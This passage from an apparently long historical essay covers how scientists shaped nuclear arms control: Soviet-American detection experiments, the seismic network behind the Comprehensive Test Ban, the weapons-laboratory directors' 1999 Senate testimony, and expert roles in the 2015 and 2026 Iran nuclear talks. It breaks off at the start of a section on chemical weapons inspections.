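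Velikhov and Cochran next turned to cruise missiles at sea. The Soviet government wanted to limit the American ones, but American negotiators objected that nobody could tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. On July 5, 1989, Velikhov borrowed the *Slava*, the flagship of the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, for one day, with a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers.

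Plutonium gives off neutrons because some of its atoms, mostly plutonium-240, split spontaneously. A Soviet neutron detector strapped to the side of a helicopter picked up the warhead's neutrons from up to 70 meters away. On deck, Soviet physicists recorded the energies of the warhead's gamma rays with a cooled germanium detector. These energies can be used to identify the material that emitted the rays. Cochran and the American physicist Steve Fetter took similar readings with an American instrument, and Fetter and others published the results in *Science* in 1990.

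A detector could reveal a warhead on a ship, at least at close range and with a cooperative crew. It could not have searched a fleet at sea, because at ten times the distance the neutron signal would be at least a hundred times weaker. Soviet physicists later disclosed that they had already flown the system over American ships that carried nuclear weapons. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union removed nuclear cruise missiles from their ships through separate pledges, without inspections of this kind.

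### Why people believed them, and why some did not

The American scientists' independence helped them at home, because the administration could not suppress their data or tell them what to conclude. Their access to Soviet territory mattered even more. Pentagon witnesses could say that seismologists had no hard data from inside the Soviet Union, and the Kazakh stations began to supply some. The scientists also published their work. In 1989 a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past Soviet tests, and outside scientists found that estimates from Norwegian readings matched the listed yields within 30 percent for four of them, which is a small sample. The American government held yields for six more explosions and refused to release them, although Moscow had reportedly agreed to their release.

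The American scientists were more independent than their Soviet counterparts. Velikhov advised Gorbachev, who wanted to embarrass Washington into halting its tests, and no private group in the Soviet Union could have let foreigners into Kazakhstan without him. The Soviet testing halt also hindered the Soviet military less than it seemed to, since the Soviets set off 61 underground explosions from 1984 through 1987 and the Americans 62. NRDC called itself an "honest broker" in a document that gave the project's purpose as demonstrating that verification was no obstacle to a ban. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticized the project in public.

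The scientists best answered the charge that they served propaganda by reporting things their hosts would not have liked. In 1987 Velikhov took Cochran, three members of Congress and some journalists to the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow said was for tracking satellites. The visitors' findings showed that neither government had told the whole story. They concluded that the radar was for early warning, which the ABM Treaty did not allow so far inland. They also found that it was too fragile, and its wavelength too long, to direct a missile defense, which some Americans feared it would do.

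The independent scientists gave nothing away, but they were more exposed to the charge of amateur diplomacy because, like participants in unofficial talks on AI decades later, they had no authority to commit a government. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey put 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while still complaining that seismologists lacked Soviet data. An American university consortium then negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet Academy, and the Geological Survey became a partner in April 1988. By 1993, 11 of about 20 planned stations were running. Seismologists representing governments were meanwhile testing a worldwide data exchange through an official group in Geneva.

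### Scientists or leaders?

Von Hippel and colleagues are proud of what they did, but they give Gorbachev the main role and say that they and many others helped. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives networks like theirs a larger role. He argues that the centralized Soviet system made it hard for outside ideas to get in, but that those with the top leader's support could become policy very quickly. Velikhov's weekend of seeking approval fits this argument well. Barth, the historian of the 1958 conference, later called the scientists of the 1980s "catalysts of change."

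Those who credit the leaders can point out that Gorbachev had offered on-site inspection in January 1986, four months before the Moscow workshop. In December 1987, he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's missile bases. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that after the testing halt failed to persuade Washington, Moscow had mostly wanted "not to offend" it, because Moscow wanted larger arms cuts. If that is right, Soviet leaders gave up the scientists' main goal when it conflicted with those cuts.

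Leaders probably decided whether monitoring would be allowed, while the scientists influenced what form it took and how soon it began. Without NRDC, there might still have been some monitoring on Soviet soil by 1990, but official negotiators seem unlikely to have placed instruments near the Soviet test site in the summer of 1986. The scientists had less success with their own government, which did not want the evidence they brought back and resisted it for years. American testing stopped only in 1992, after Congress forced a halt on an unwilling president, and the collapse of the Soviet Union was a major reason.

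### Laboratory to laboratory

Some of the private work led directly to official programs on nuclear material. From 1990 to 1993 NRDC, the Federation of American Scientists and a Soviet foreign ministry official ran workshops that included scientists from the weapons laboratories. At the Washington workshop in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The Clinton administration took up the idea. Over the next two decades Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. The diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel used by American nuclear power plants.

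Fetter showed that traces of other elements in a reactor's graphite reveal how many neutrons have passed through it, and therefore how much plutonium the reactor has made. Inspectors could use this to check a country's declared stockpile against what its old reactors produced. An American government laboratory confirmed that the method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it.

The weapons laboratories soon began working together themselves. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited their Russian counterparts in February 1992, and from 1994 American and Russian laboratories cooperated on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, for example by installing radiation detectors at doorways to catch workers carrying it out. A related exchange on warhead safety and security lasted until 2005. The scientists agreed on security rules beforehand and shared procedures and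 general techniques, but not weapon designs. The cooperation was helped by the fact that theft by a third party threatened both countries, so neither had to accuse the other of cheating.

American laboratories began a similar exchange with China in 1994. It ended in 1999, when a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and contacts between the two countries' weapons scientists became politically dangerous in Washington.

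## The comprehensive test ban: shared experiments and a Senate defeat

The seismologists who tested a worldwide data exchange in Geneva in the 1980s worked from 1976 until 1996, when diplomats built their design into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, six days after the directors of the three American weapons laboratories told a committee how confident they were that warheads would stay reliable without tests.

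### A group with a narrow job

Seismologists had met at the Geneva disarmament conference several times since 1958. After the July 1973 meeting, according to Console (2025) in *The GSE Story*, Swedish researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman decided that occasional meetings would not lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with instructions from the diplomats. Sweden proposed one, and on July 22, 1976, the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts.

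The Group was to specify a network of existing or planned seismic stations, the communication links, and the centers that would collect the data and locate the source of each tremor. Nobody asked it how large a hidden explosion a government could tolerate or how many inspections a treaty needed, the questions that had caused trouble for the scientists of 1958 and 1959. The Soviet Union did not attend the first session but had joined by August 1977.

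By March 1978 the Group had a design. More than fifty observatories would send brief readings of every signal they recorded, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request. The technology of the time allowed little more. Seismologists sent their readings by telex at 80 bits a second, so a line running all day carried less than a megabyte. Today's system moves about 36 gigabytes a day.

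American, British and Soviet diplomats were separately negotiating a test ban in those years. Their talks stopped in 1980, but the Group kept meeting. It had only two chairmen in twenty years, and one secretary, Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, an insiders' account, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna credit much of the Group's success to the trust that built up among its members.

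### Three tests

The Group tried out its ideas in three worldwide exercises, mostly on natural earthquakes.

| Test | Dates | Countries | Stations | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 15 to December 14, 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| Second | April 22 to June 9, 1991 | 34 | 60 | The same three and Canberra |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 by the end | 133 by the end | Arlington |

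In the first test, stations exchanged only the brief readings, over the network that the world's weather services use. The test showed that the stations needed better equipment and common standards. Mismatched instruments had caused a quarrel at the 1959 talks, but they did much less harm in this exercise, on which no government's treaty position depended.

The Soviet delegation had been cautious for years and had kept its experts away from workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, the month the first unofficial American station opened in Kazakhstan, the Soviet ambassador suggested that countries exchange full recordings as well. The following May a Soviet party visited NORSAR. A Norwegian diplomat reported that Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's atomic energy minister, turned to his colleagues during the demonstration and said "amazing." The Group could redesign the system only because Soviet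 policy had changed.

The second test used full recordings. The four centers each analyzed the data and took turns merging the results into one list. Having centers in several countries may have looked politically safer, because no single government would control the findings. After the test, the Group concluded that a monitoring system should have only one center.

The test also showed that the software was inadequate. Each station reports many signals a day, and the center has to decide which came from the same event. Older programs guessed a location and then tried combinations of signals. NORSAR had developed another method in 1989, in which the computer covers the globe with a grid of 2,562 points. For each point and each moment, it works out when waves from an event there would reach every station, and counts the stations that recorded a signal at the right time. If enough did, it declares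 an event.

A related NORSAR method estimates the largest explosion that could have happened at a given place and time without the network detecting it. Officials need a figure like this to decide how much doubt to accept, and nobody could have supplied a reliable one in 1958.

The third test was a rehearsal of the complete seismic system. About 50 people worked full time at the Arlington center, which cost the United States roughly $30 million a year. Ringdal (1996) reported that it had taken much longer than expected to recruit countries, and that many joined only with training, money or equipment from others.

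### From the tests to the treaty

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1990, and the United States and Britain stopped in 1992. The Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva body was now called, negotiated the treaty from 1994 to 1996, having decided beforehand to take the Group's work into account. Negotiators chose most of the 50 primary seismic stations from those in the Group's third test. They also accepted, with small changes, the Group's list of auxiliary stations, which help to locate events that the primary stations detect. The Arlington center later gave its software to the treaty organization in Vienna.

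The negotiators had less information about the other three kinds of monitoring, which detect radioactive particles and gases, low-frequency sound in the air, and sound in the ocean. A few countries knew these methods well but had shared little, so the experts first had to establish what each method could do.

This suggests that the Group saved the negotiators time, though perhaps less than twenty years. The experts settled the other three networks within the same negotiation without comparable trials, although they could use the seismic system as a model. Daley, who considers the Group a partial precedent for AI, thinks any counterpart would have to work much faster. But the Group spent much of its twenty years waiting for governments. It produced its basic design in less than two years, and that design survives in the system running today.

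The scientists left the most political questions to the diplomats. The Vienna center lists events and can screen out those that look natural, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a bomb. The diplomats also dropped the quota of inspections that had deadlocked the talks in 1963. A country that suspects a violation must instead win 30 of the 51 votes on an executive council. Inspectors may then search up to 1,000 square kilometers, so the network has to locate the event to within about 18 kilometers, the radius of a circle of that area.

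The hardest dispute was over when the treaty would take effect. The diplomats decided that 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors, would have to ratify it first, which gave each of them a veto. India objected to this rule and to the lack of a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The conference could act only by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10, 1996, by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton was the first to sign it.

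### What the network has caught

The monitoring system has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and the organization had certified 303 of these 337 facilities by late 2021. Many of the best seismic stations are arrays, groups of instruments a short distance apart. A computer shifts their recordings so that waves from one direction line up, then adds them. With 25 instruments, the signal grows 25 times, but random noise grows only about 5 times (the square root of 25). An array of that size can therefore detect signals roughly a fifth as strong as a single instrument can, a difference of about 0.7 in magnitude. In December 1988, an array of this kind in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of 0.2 kilotons about 4,000 kilometers away.

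North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the system detected all of them. By most estimates the first was smaller than a kiloton, a size at which the 1958 experts had promised little ability to detect tests. But North Korea announced its tests and did not try to muffle them, so they are weaker evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a country had carefully hidden.

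An older case shows that an explosion can go unidentified even when an instrument records it. In September 1979 Soviet engineers set off an explosion of a third of a kiloton beside a coal mine in Ukraine to clear the mine of methane. NORSAR's computer detected it from 2,200 kilometers away but placed it almost 500 kilometers from the mine, and an analyst left it out of the published bulletin because the signal was poor. Apparently nobody outside the Soviet Union knew what it was until the newspaper *Izvestiya* reported it in 1992. Ringdal and colleagues are confident that today's network would locate such an explosion and flag it as suspicious.

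### The laboratory directors testify

By the time the treaty reached the Senate, much of the argument was about American warheads. The United States had conducted 1,000 nuclear tests, but none since 1992. The Energy Department was trying to replace testing with stockpile stewardship, a program that combined supercomputer simulations, experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and regular weapon inspections. As a further safeguard, Clinton had promised that the president could withdraw from the treaty if the laboratories could no longer vouch for an essential type of warhead.

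The directors appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee on October 7, 1999. All three had certified the warheads each year without asking for a test, and they supported the stewardship program, but none would promise that it would succeed.

Bruce Tarter, who directed Livermore, was the most hopeful. In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1999), he gave the program an "excellent chance" if the government supported it steadily, but added that it was "not a sure thing." The scientists who had worked on real tests would soon retire, and they had about a decade to build the new tools and train their successors.

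In *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (1999), John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, also said he was confident, provided that the program had full support. But he said that budget shortfalls, extra work and a growing number of problems in the weapons were "reducing my confidence level each year." Some of those problems would probably have led to a nuclear test in earlier years, though his staff had solved them without one. Nobody knew whether the plutonium in old warheads would deteriorate gradually or fail suddenly in many weapons at once. Browne also could not yet say what finding would make him ask for a test.

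Paul Robinson was the bluntest, in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (Robinson, 1999). He ran Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, and had earlier negotiated the verification terms that got the 150-kiloton treaty through the Senate. He said that giving up tests meant choosing "to live with uncertainty," and that nobody could prove the program would work. The directors had called the program the best way to maintain the weapons without testing, but he pointed out that they had been told to consider only methods that didn't involve testing. He also said that nobody could verify a ban that covered even the smallest explosions.

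Robinson noted that, by tradition, nobody vets the directors' testimony in advance. That made the three men credible, but it meant the administration could not control what its own witnesses said. The directors also had a financial interest, since the committee helped set their budgets and warnings about shortfalls might bring in money. Still, Robinson acknowledged the limits of his expertise, telling the senators that whether the risk was acceptable was a policy question, and that they had to weigh it against the benefits of a worldwide ban.

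### How senators used the answers

Supporters and opponents of the treaty could each quote testimony that helped their case. Defense Secretary William Cohen had told the committee the day before the directors testified that scientists had made "significant breakthroughs" in simulating nuclear explosions, according to the International Information Programs text of his testimony. Robert Barker, a former weapon designer who had defended the Reagan administration's doubts about Soviet testing in 1987, spoke on the same day as the directors. In *Statement by Dr. Robert B. Barker* (1999), he set out the risks of relying on stewardship alone. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who usually supported arms control, announced that day that he would vote no, partly because the stewardship program was unproven and years from completion.

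The treaty's opponents wanted a guarantee that no honest scientist could give, and testing had not provided one either. Browne told the committee that even with more than a thousand tests, scientists had never measured some of the key processes in a warhead. The fairer comparison was between a stockpile with occasional tests and one without them. The United States had already chosen to stop testing, so rejecting the treaty did not make its warheads more reliable.

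On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it, and no Democrat voted against it.

The directors' candor probably did not decide the result. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, had been gathering votes against the treaty for months before the hearings. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reports that soon after the vote was scheduled, it was clear that the treaty was far short of approval. Many senators on both sides then wanted to postpone the vote, but that required unanimous consent and a few refused. The testimony gave undecided Republicans a respectable reason to vote no. Unqualified assurances from the directors might have won some of them over and narrowed the defeat, but the treaty fell 19 votes short, and opponents had other experts to call on.

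Two committees of the National Academies later studied the same questions. The first, which included Wolfgang Panofsky, reported in 2002 that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing warheads under the treaty if the government provided enough money and directed it well. It also judged that, once the monitoring system was complete, a cheater could not be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons. The second committee reached much the same view of the warheads in 2012 and found that monitoring had improved more than the first had predicted. Both committees attached a condition about resources, as the directors had. Mostly the evidence had changed, since by 2012 the laboratories had gone twenty years without needing a test, compared with seven in 1999.

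### Where the treaty stands

The treaty was still not in force in September 2026, thirty years after its adoption, although Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes all its signatories as complying. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts 187 signatures and 178 ratifications. Of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Older counts give eight because Russia did not withdraw its ratification until 2023.

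The network operates anyway, under a commission that countries set up in 1996 to prepare for the treaty. Governments receive its data every day. But until the treaty takes effect, a country that sees a suspicious signal cannot request an on-site inspection under its terms.

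## The Iran nuclear talks of 2015 and 2026

The American nuclear laboratories returned to arms control in the 2010s, when the United States and five other powers were negotiating with Iran over its uranium enrichment. The talks produced an agreement in July 2015, and two scientists with senior government jobs did much of the technical bargaining. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018. In February 2026 he sent Steve Witkoff, a real estate developer, and Jared Kushner, his son-in-law, to negotiate a new one. Two days after they met the Iranians in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

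### Two scientists join the talks

By early 2015, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, were stuck on several scientific points, according to a later talk by Ernest Moniz covered by the Harvard Kennedy School Student Review. Moniz, a nuclear physicist who was then the US energy secretary, joined the talks together with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization. Salehi had earned his doctorate at MIT, where Moniz taught for decades. In an interview translated by MEMRI, Salehi said that he had asked for Moniz specifically and that the Americans agreed within hours.

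Both men had far more authority than the scientists of 1958, who waited six days for an answer from Washington that never came. Moniz sat in the cabinet and ran the department that owns the laboratories. Salehi was a vice president who, by his own account, had persuaded Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to allow secret talks with the Americans through Oman before 2013. Those talks bypassed the formal negotiations, as Kissinger's back channel had, but mostly settled whether serious talks could start.

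Salehi's condition was that the United States accept Iranian enrichment. He said the sultan of Oman told Iran's president in a 2013 letter that the United States had done so. American officials denied recognizing any right to enrich, but they came to accept that Iran would keep some centrifuges, and by the time Moniz and Salehi met, the main question was how many it would keep.

### Breakout time

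Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that bombs and most reactors need. Power reactors usually run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons use about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and plants link them in groups called cascades. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make the weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and that amount is usually taken as about 25 kilograms. Breakout time does not include the time needed to build the bomb.

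Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. The table uses the standard formula and assumes that an IR-1, Iran's basic centrifuge, does 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550 a year. The times are rough and leave out the weeks engineers would need to rearrange the cascades.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb | Work still to do | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
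|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 5,500 kg | 4,800 units | 13 months |
| 3.67% | 750 kg | 1,300 units | 3.5 months |
| 20% | 115 kg | 390 units | 1 month |
| 60% | 38 kg | 100 units | 8 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes at the beginning, because the centrifuges then have the most unwanted material to remove. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent has already had nearly three-quarters of that work done.

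According to SIPRI's summary, the framework the parties reached in Lausanne in April 2015 cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104. Only 5,060 of these could enrich uranium for the next ten years, and none could enrich it above 3.67 percent. The final agreement also limited Iran's stock to 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium.

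Each limit depended on the others. With an unlimited stock of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb in 3.5 months. The permitted stock was only about a quarter of what one bomb requires, so it shortened the breakout time from 13 months to about ten. But 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 20 percent would have been more than enough for a bomb, and the breakout time would have fallen to a month. If Iran had run all 19,000 centrifuges, it could have produced the material from natural uranium in less than four months. Official estimates, on slightly different assumptions, put the breakout time under the deal at about a year, up from two or three months.

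Using breakout time, the experts could work out how much smaller Iran's uranium stock would have to be if it wanted more centrifuges. They could not calculate whether a year was long enough. The Obama administration chose that figure because it thought a year would give it time to detect a violation and respond. The scientists of 1958 had ended up making this kind of choice themselves.

### What the two men settled

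Moniz said in The World's *Of course two MIT alums got the ball rolling* (2015) that he and Salehi "were able to march through quite a few issues" in Switzerland. Accounts of the talks do not identify who was responsible for each clause, but the enrichment plant at Fordow shows what a technical compromise could do. Fordow is under a mountain, which made it hard to bomb, and Iran would not close it. The agreement, as quoted by the blog emptywheel, left 1,044 centrifuges there in six cascades. Two cascades would spin without uranium until engineers adapted them to make stable isotopes, and the other four would stand idle. The arrangement let Iran say that Fordow was open and let the Americans say that it enriched no uranium.

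Negotiators faced a similar question about what Iran should do with its excess low-enriched uranium. An interim deal in 2013 had let Iran turn half of its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent into powder for reactor fuel, but chemists can turn the powder back into gas. The Arms Control Association's *The Lausanne Framework and a Final Nuclear Deal with Iran* reports Moniz's position that this time Iran would have to dilute the excess or ship it out.

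Moniz could also consult the laboratories. *In U.S. Labs, a Race to Stop Iran* (Sanger and Broad, 2015) described a secret replica of Iran's nuclear facilities, located at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the laboratories' proposals for redesigning Iranian plants. Scientists there could try out an idea on equipment like Iran's before Moniz accepted it. Few of the experts in the earlier cases had anything comparable.

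The last round in Vienna still took 18 days and produced a 159-page text, according to The Nation's *Behind the Scenes*. Much of the remaining disagreement was political, including the timing of sanctions relief and how to deal with Iran's past work on weapons. By then Salehi was suggesting in public that the technical disputes were over. Some American officials saw this as a way to blame Washington if the talks failed, according to a 2015 news report archived by News Sniffer. In Iran, generals and clerics distrusted negotiators who, like Salehi, had studied in the West.

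### Moniz and Congress

Moniz then defended the agreement on Capitol Hill and in speeches. AIP's *Energy Secretary Moniz Highlights Science in Speech on Iran Agreement* (2015) excerpts one speech in which he said that his department's nuclear expertise "inspires confidence" in the technical side of the deal. He had done similar work in 1999, when he led the small team that restarted the stalled program under which Russia diluted weapons uranium for American reactors. The laboratories had developed instruments for that program to measure enrichment as the uranium was blended, and inspectors would use similar ones in Iran.

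This made him a much better witness on centrifuges than Kerry, but he wasn't neutral, because he worked for the president and was defending a deal he had negotiated. The laboratory directors who testified on the test ban in 1999 were freer to say things that hurt the administration's case.

He also couldn't use his knowledge to answer the critics' main objection. Joseph (2015), a former under secretary of state, complained in the speech *The Iran Nuclear Negotiations* that the American position had moved in only one direction. David Horovitz, the founding editor of The Times of Israel, told The World that the talks had shifted from dismantling Iran's facilities to "freezing and inspecting." An estimate of how long 5,060 centrifuges would take to make enough uranium for a bomb doesn't address the objection that Iran should have none.

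On September 10, 2015, all the Senate's Republicans and four Democrats tried to force a vote on a resolution against the deal, but their 58 votes were two short. Moniz probably helped to reassure some of the 42 Democrats and independents who held firm, but he did not win over any Republican senators. The procedure helped the deal more than any witness could, because a treaty would have needed a two-thirds majority, as the test ban treaty did in 1999, and 42 votes would have been 25 short. The administration avoided that rule by not submitting the agreement as a treaty, which also allowed Trump to leave it in May 2018 without asking the Senate.

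### Geneva, February 2026

After the American withdrawal, Iran went far beyond the old limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for 11 bombs according to the table. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. American intelligence reported in March 2026 that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment program, so Iran had the material but apparently could not enrich it further.

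Witkoff and Kushner met the Iranians three times in February 2026, with Oman mediating. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, brought a written proposal to the third meeting, in Geneva on February 26. Under the proposal, Iran would pause most enrichment for several years, then resume it at up to 20 percent to fuel research reactors, using as many as 30 cascades of the faster IR-6 centrifuge. It would not build up a stock of enriched gas and would dilute its 60 percent material. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026), an analysis for the Arms Control Association, is the source for most of this description. Davenport had not seen the document and relied on officials familiar with it.

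Witkoff and Kushner seem to have had no American nuclear specialists with them in Geneva. Diplomatic's *Was diplomacy with Iran really doomed to fail?* says they "apparently" had none, and Harici relays the same claim from a former official who spoke to The Guardian. However, some laboratory experts had joined them in Oman before the war, according to Axios' *Trump's Iran envoys quietly convene nuclear experts in Tennessee* (2026). Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), took part in Geneva. Axios' *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks were "positive," senior U.S. official says* (2026) reported that specialists from both sides were to meet in Vienna the following week, but the war started before they could.

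A related dispute concerns whether Jonathan Powell, Britain's national security adviser, was in Geneva for the talks. The Guardian's *UK security adviser attended US-Iran talks and judged deal was within reach* (2026) cited three sources who said he was. The prime minister's spokesperson denied it the next day, according to MacAskill and Piper's *UK security adviser was not part of final US-Iran talks* (2026).

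The administration blames Iran for the lack of expert review. The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* reports, from a briefing by two officials, that the Iranians barred the envoys from taking the proposal back to Washington. One of the officials read it quickly on the spot and was "dismayed," and the Americans went over it with Grossi. If the Iranians did impose that rule, the envoys had a strong reason to have a centrifuge engineer on site. But The Daily Signal quotes one official as saying that Iran wanted to draw the Americans into a long process "with meetings and experts."

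### The alleged misreadings

Davenport worked from recordings and transcripts of two briefings Witkoff gave reporters on February 28 and March 3. Most of the errors she found concern the Tehran Research Reactor. The United States supplied the reactor in the 1960s to make medical isotopes, and it now runs on fuel enriched to 20 percent. Witkoff said Iran was stockpiling seven or eight years' worth of fuel there and that its only other use was to move toward weapons grade.

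Witkoff correctly gave the quantity as 45.5 kilograms, a figure the IAEA had already published. The uranium was in finished fuel assemblies for a reactor that uses five to seven kilograms a year. But a bomb would take about 115 kilograms of uranium at that enrichment level, and Iran would first have to turn the assemblies back into gas, using a conversion plant that Israel had destroyed. Witkoff also said, wrongly, that enrichment was going on at the reactor. He said the IAEA had not been able to inspect in Iran since the bombing, but although Iran was keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, they had visited this reactor in December 2025.

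The number seven also appears in The Times of Israel's account, but there the officials said Iran was asking to produce more than seven times the uranium that medical work required. That may have been a separate calculation, or somebody may have confused a seven-year supply in storage with a request to produce seven times what was needed.

Witkoff's other main complaint was the 20 percent ceiling, which he said would "peel off two months from the enrichment cycle." Davenport could not tell where the two months came from. The figure would be roughly right for the plant allowed by the 2015 deal, which the table shows needing 3.5 months from 3.67 percent and one month from 20 percent. Iran was proposing a much more powerful plant. If a cascade holds about 170 IR-6s and each does five times the work of an IR-1, 30 cascades could get from 3.67 percent to a bomb's worth in about three weeks, and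 from 20 percent in less than a week. Even starting with no enriched stock, they would need only about two and a half months.

The size of the plant was a good technical objection to the proposal, but Witkoff concentrated on a weaker one. The officials did warn that Iran would have been only weeks from enough material for a bomb, which is correct if Iran kept a stock of enriched uranium but too pessimistic if it honored its offer not to. Davenport thinks the plan was too permissive as written, but probably an opening bid. Finding out whether Iran would accept less would have required asking how many cascades it really needed, and she found no sign of detailed discussion of monitoring either.

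Some of the smaller mistakes are hard to explain away. Witkoff was surprised to learn that Iran makes its own centrifuges, which it has done for decades. He called the sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan "industrial reactors," though Natanz and Fordow are enrichment plants and none of the three is a power station. He said that Iran had been testing for weapons since 2003, the year American intelligence believes the organized weapons program stopped. This Is Beirut's *Senior Official in Trump Administration Details Postmortem for Failed Iran Nuclear Talks*, a separate account of an official's briefing, gives Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent as 1,000 kilograms. The IAEA's June 2025 figure for the stock held as gas was 184 kilograms.

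Witkoff also offered Iran free reactor fuel forever if it gave up enrichment, and took the refusal as proof of bad faith. Anyone who had followed the earlier talks would have expected Iran to refuse, since Salehi had made enrichment a condition for starting them. Iran also had little reason to rely on American fuel deliveries after the United States withdrew from the 2015 deal in 2018. The offer would have needed a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and Davenport saw no indication that Witkoff had raised this.

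The Arms Control Association exists to promote agreements like the one that failed, and Davenport wants Witkoff replaced. But her corrections mostly rest on IAEA reports that anyone can check, and nearly all the errors she lists made Iran look more deceptive than the evidence did.

### Would experts have prevented the war?

Technical experts probably would not have prevented the attack. Davenport herself thinks Trump had likely decided on war by the time the third round ended, and that only a complete Iranian surrender would have stopped it. The envoys' main conclusion was also sounder than their account of the reactor. According to The Times of Israel, Kushner told Trump they could probably get an "Obama-plus deal," a stronger version of the 2015 agreement, but that it would take months. Specialists might well have told him the same. Trump authorized the attack the next afternoon.

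The two governments also wanted different things. In 2015 the United States had already accepted some enrichment. In 2026 it wanted Iran to stop enriching, close its main sites for good and give up its uranium, although Axios reported some flexibility on enrichment. Witkoff had been inconsistent about enrichment from the start. In April 2025 he said that Iran could enrich to 3.67 percent, and a day later that it must eliminate its program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, U.S. Begin Nuclear Talks*. An Iranian official told Al Jazeera during the Geneva meeting that Iran would not dismantle its sites or ship out its uranium.

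Nate Swanson, a former State Department official who had worked on the 2025 talks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran strikes spark accusations of bad-faith diplomatic negotiations* (2026) that a deal was "never close to coming together." He blamed "mismatched objectives and approaches" and said Khamenei had grown more stubborn since the 2025 strikes. Others quoted in the article thought the talks were a ruse. The Americans were negotiating against a deadline they had set themselves, and *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks* (Brodersen, Gambrell and Lidman, 2026) described a massive American fleet gathering nearby. The head of US Central Command had attended the first meeting. In 2015, Moniz and Salehi had months to work, with no such fleet waiting on the result.

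Better advice could still have made some difference. Trump learned what Iran was offering largely from Witkoff, who believed he had caught the Iranians in a lie about the reactor. An expert could have explained that the fuel was no secret and that the centrifuges were what to bargain over. That might have made Trump more patient or given him a better argument for attacking.

The administration later recruited the experts it had lacked. By June 2026 it had a team of about 100, and Witkoff and Kushner flew to Oak Ridge to meet some of them while the two governments worked on a memorandum to end the war. *Eleven years after landmark nuclear deal* (Burkhalter, 2026) reported that the new talks, due to open in Switzerland that month, might end in something like the 2015 agreement. On July 1, Sputnik's *Kushner, Witkoff Claim 'Positive' Qatar Talks as Technical Negotiations Move Ahead* (2026),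 citing Bloomberg, reported that an American official said lower-level technical talks were progressing.

By early December the negotiations had "all but collapsed," according to Ammon News' *Iran asks Britain to broker peace deal with US*, citing The Telegraph. Iranian officials had turned to Powell, hoping he could educate the Americans about Tehran's position. The talks aren't a clean test of what experts can do, since the two countries had fought a war in between and attacks in the Strait of Hormuz were increasing again.

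## Industry experts in the chemical and biological weapons talks

Government laboratories advised the Americans on Iran, but in the talks on chemical and biological weapons, private companies held much of the technical knowledge. These companies would also have to admit inspectors, as AI companies would under many proposed limits. Chemical manufacturers helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. The drug industry resisted a similar inspection system for biological weapons, and the United States rejected it in 2001.

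A ban on chemical weapons has to cover ordinary factories because many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. A solvent in some ballpoint pen ink is one chemical step from mustard gas. In 1985 Sweden proposed sorting chemicals by the risk they posed, and the negotiators adopted its approach. The table gives the treaty's rules for routine visits, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment summarized them in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993).

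| What the plant handles | Notice of a visit | Length of a visit |
|---|---|---|
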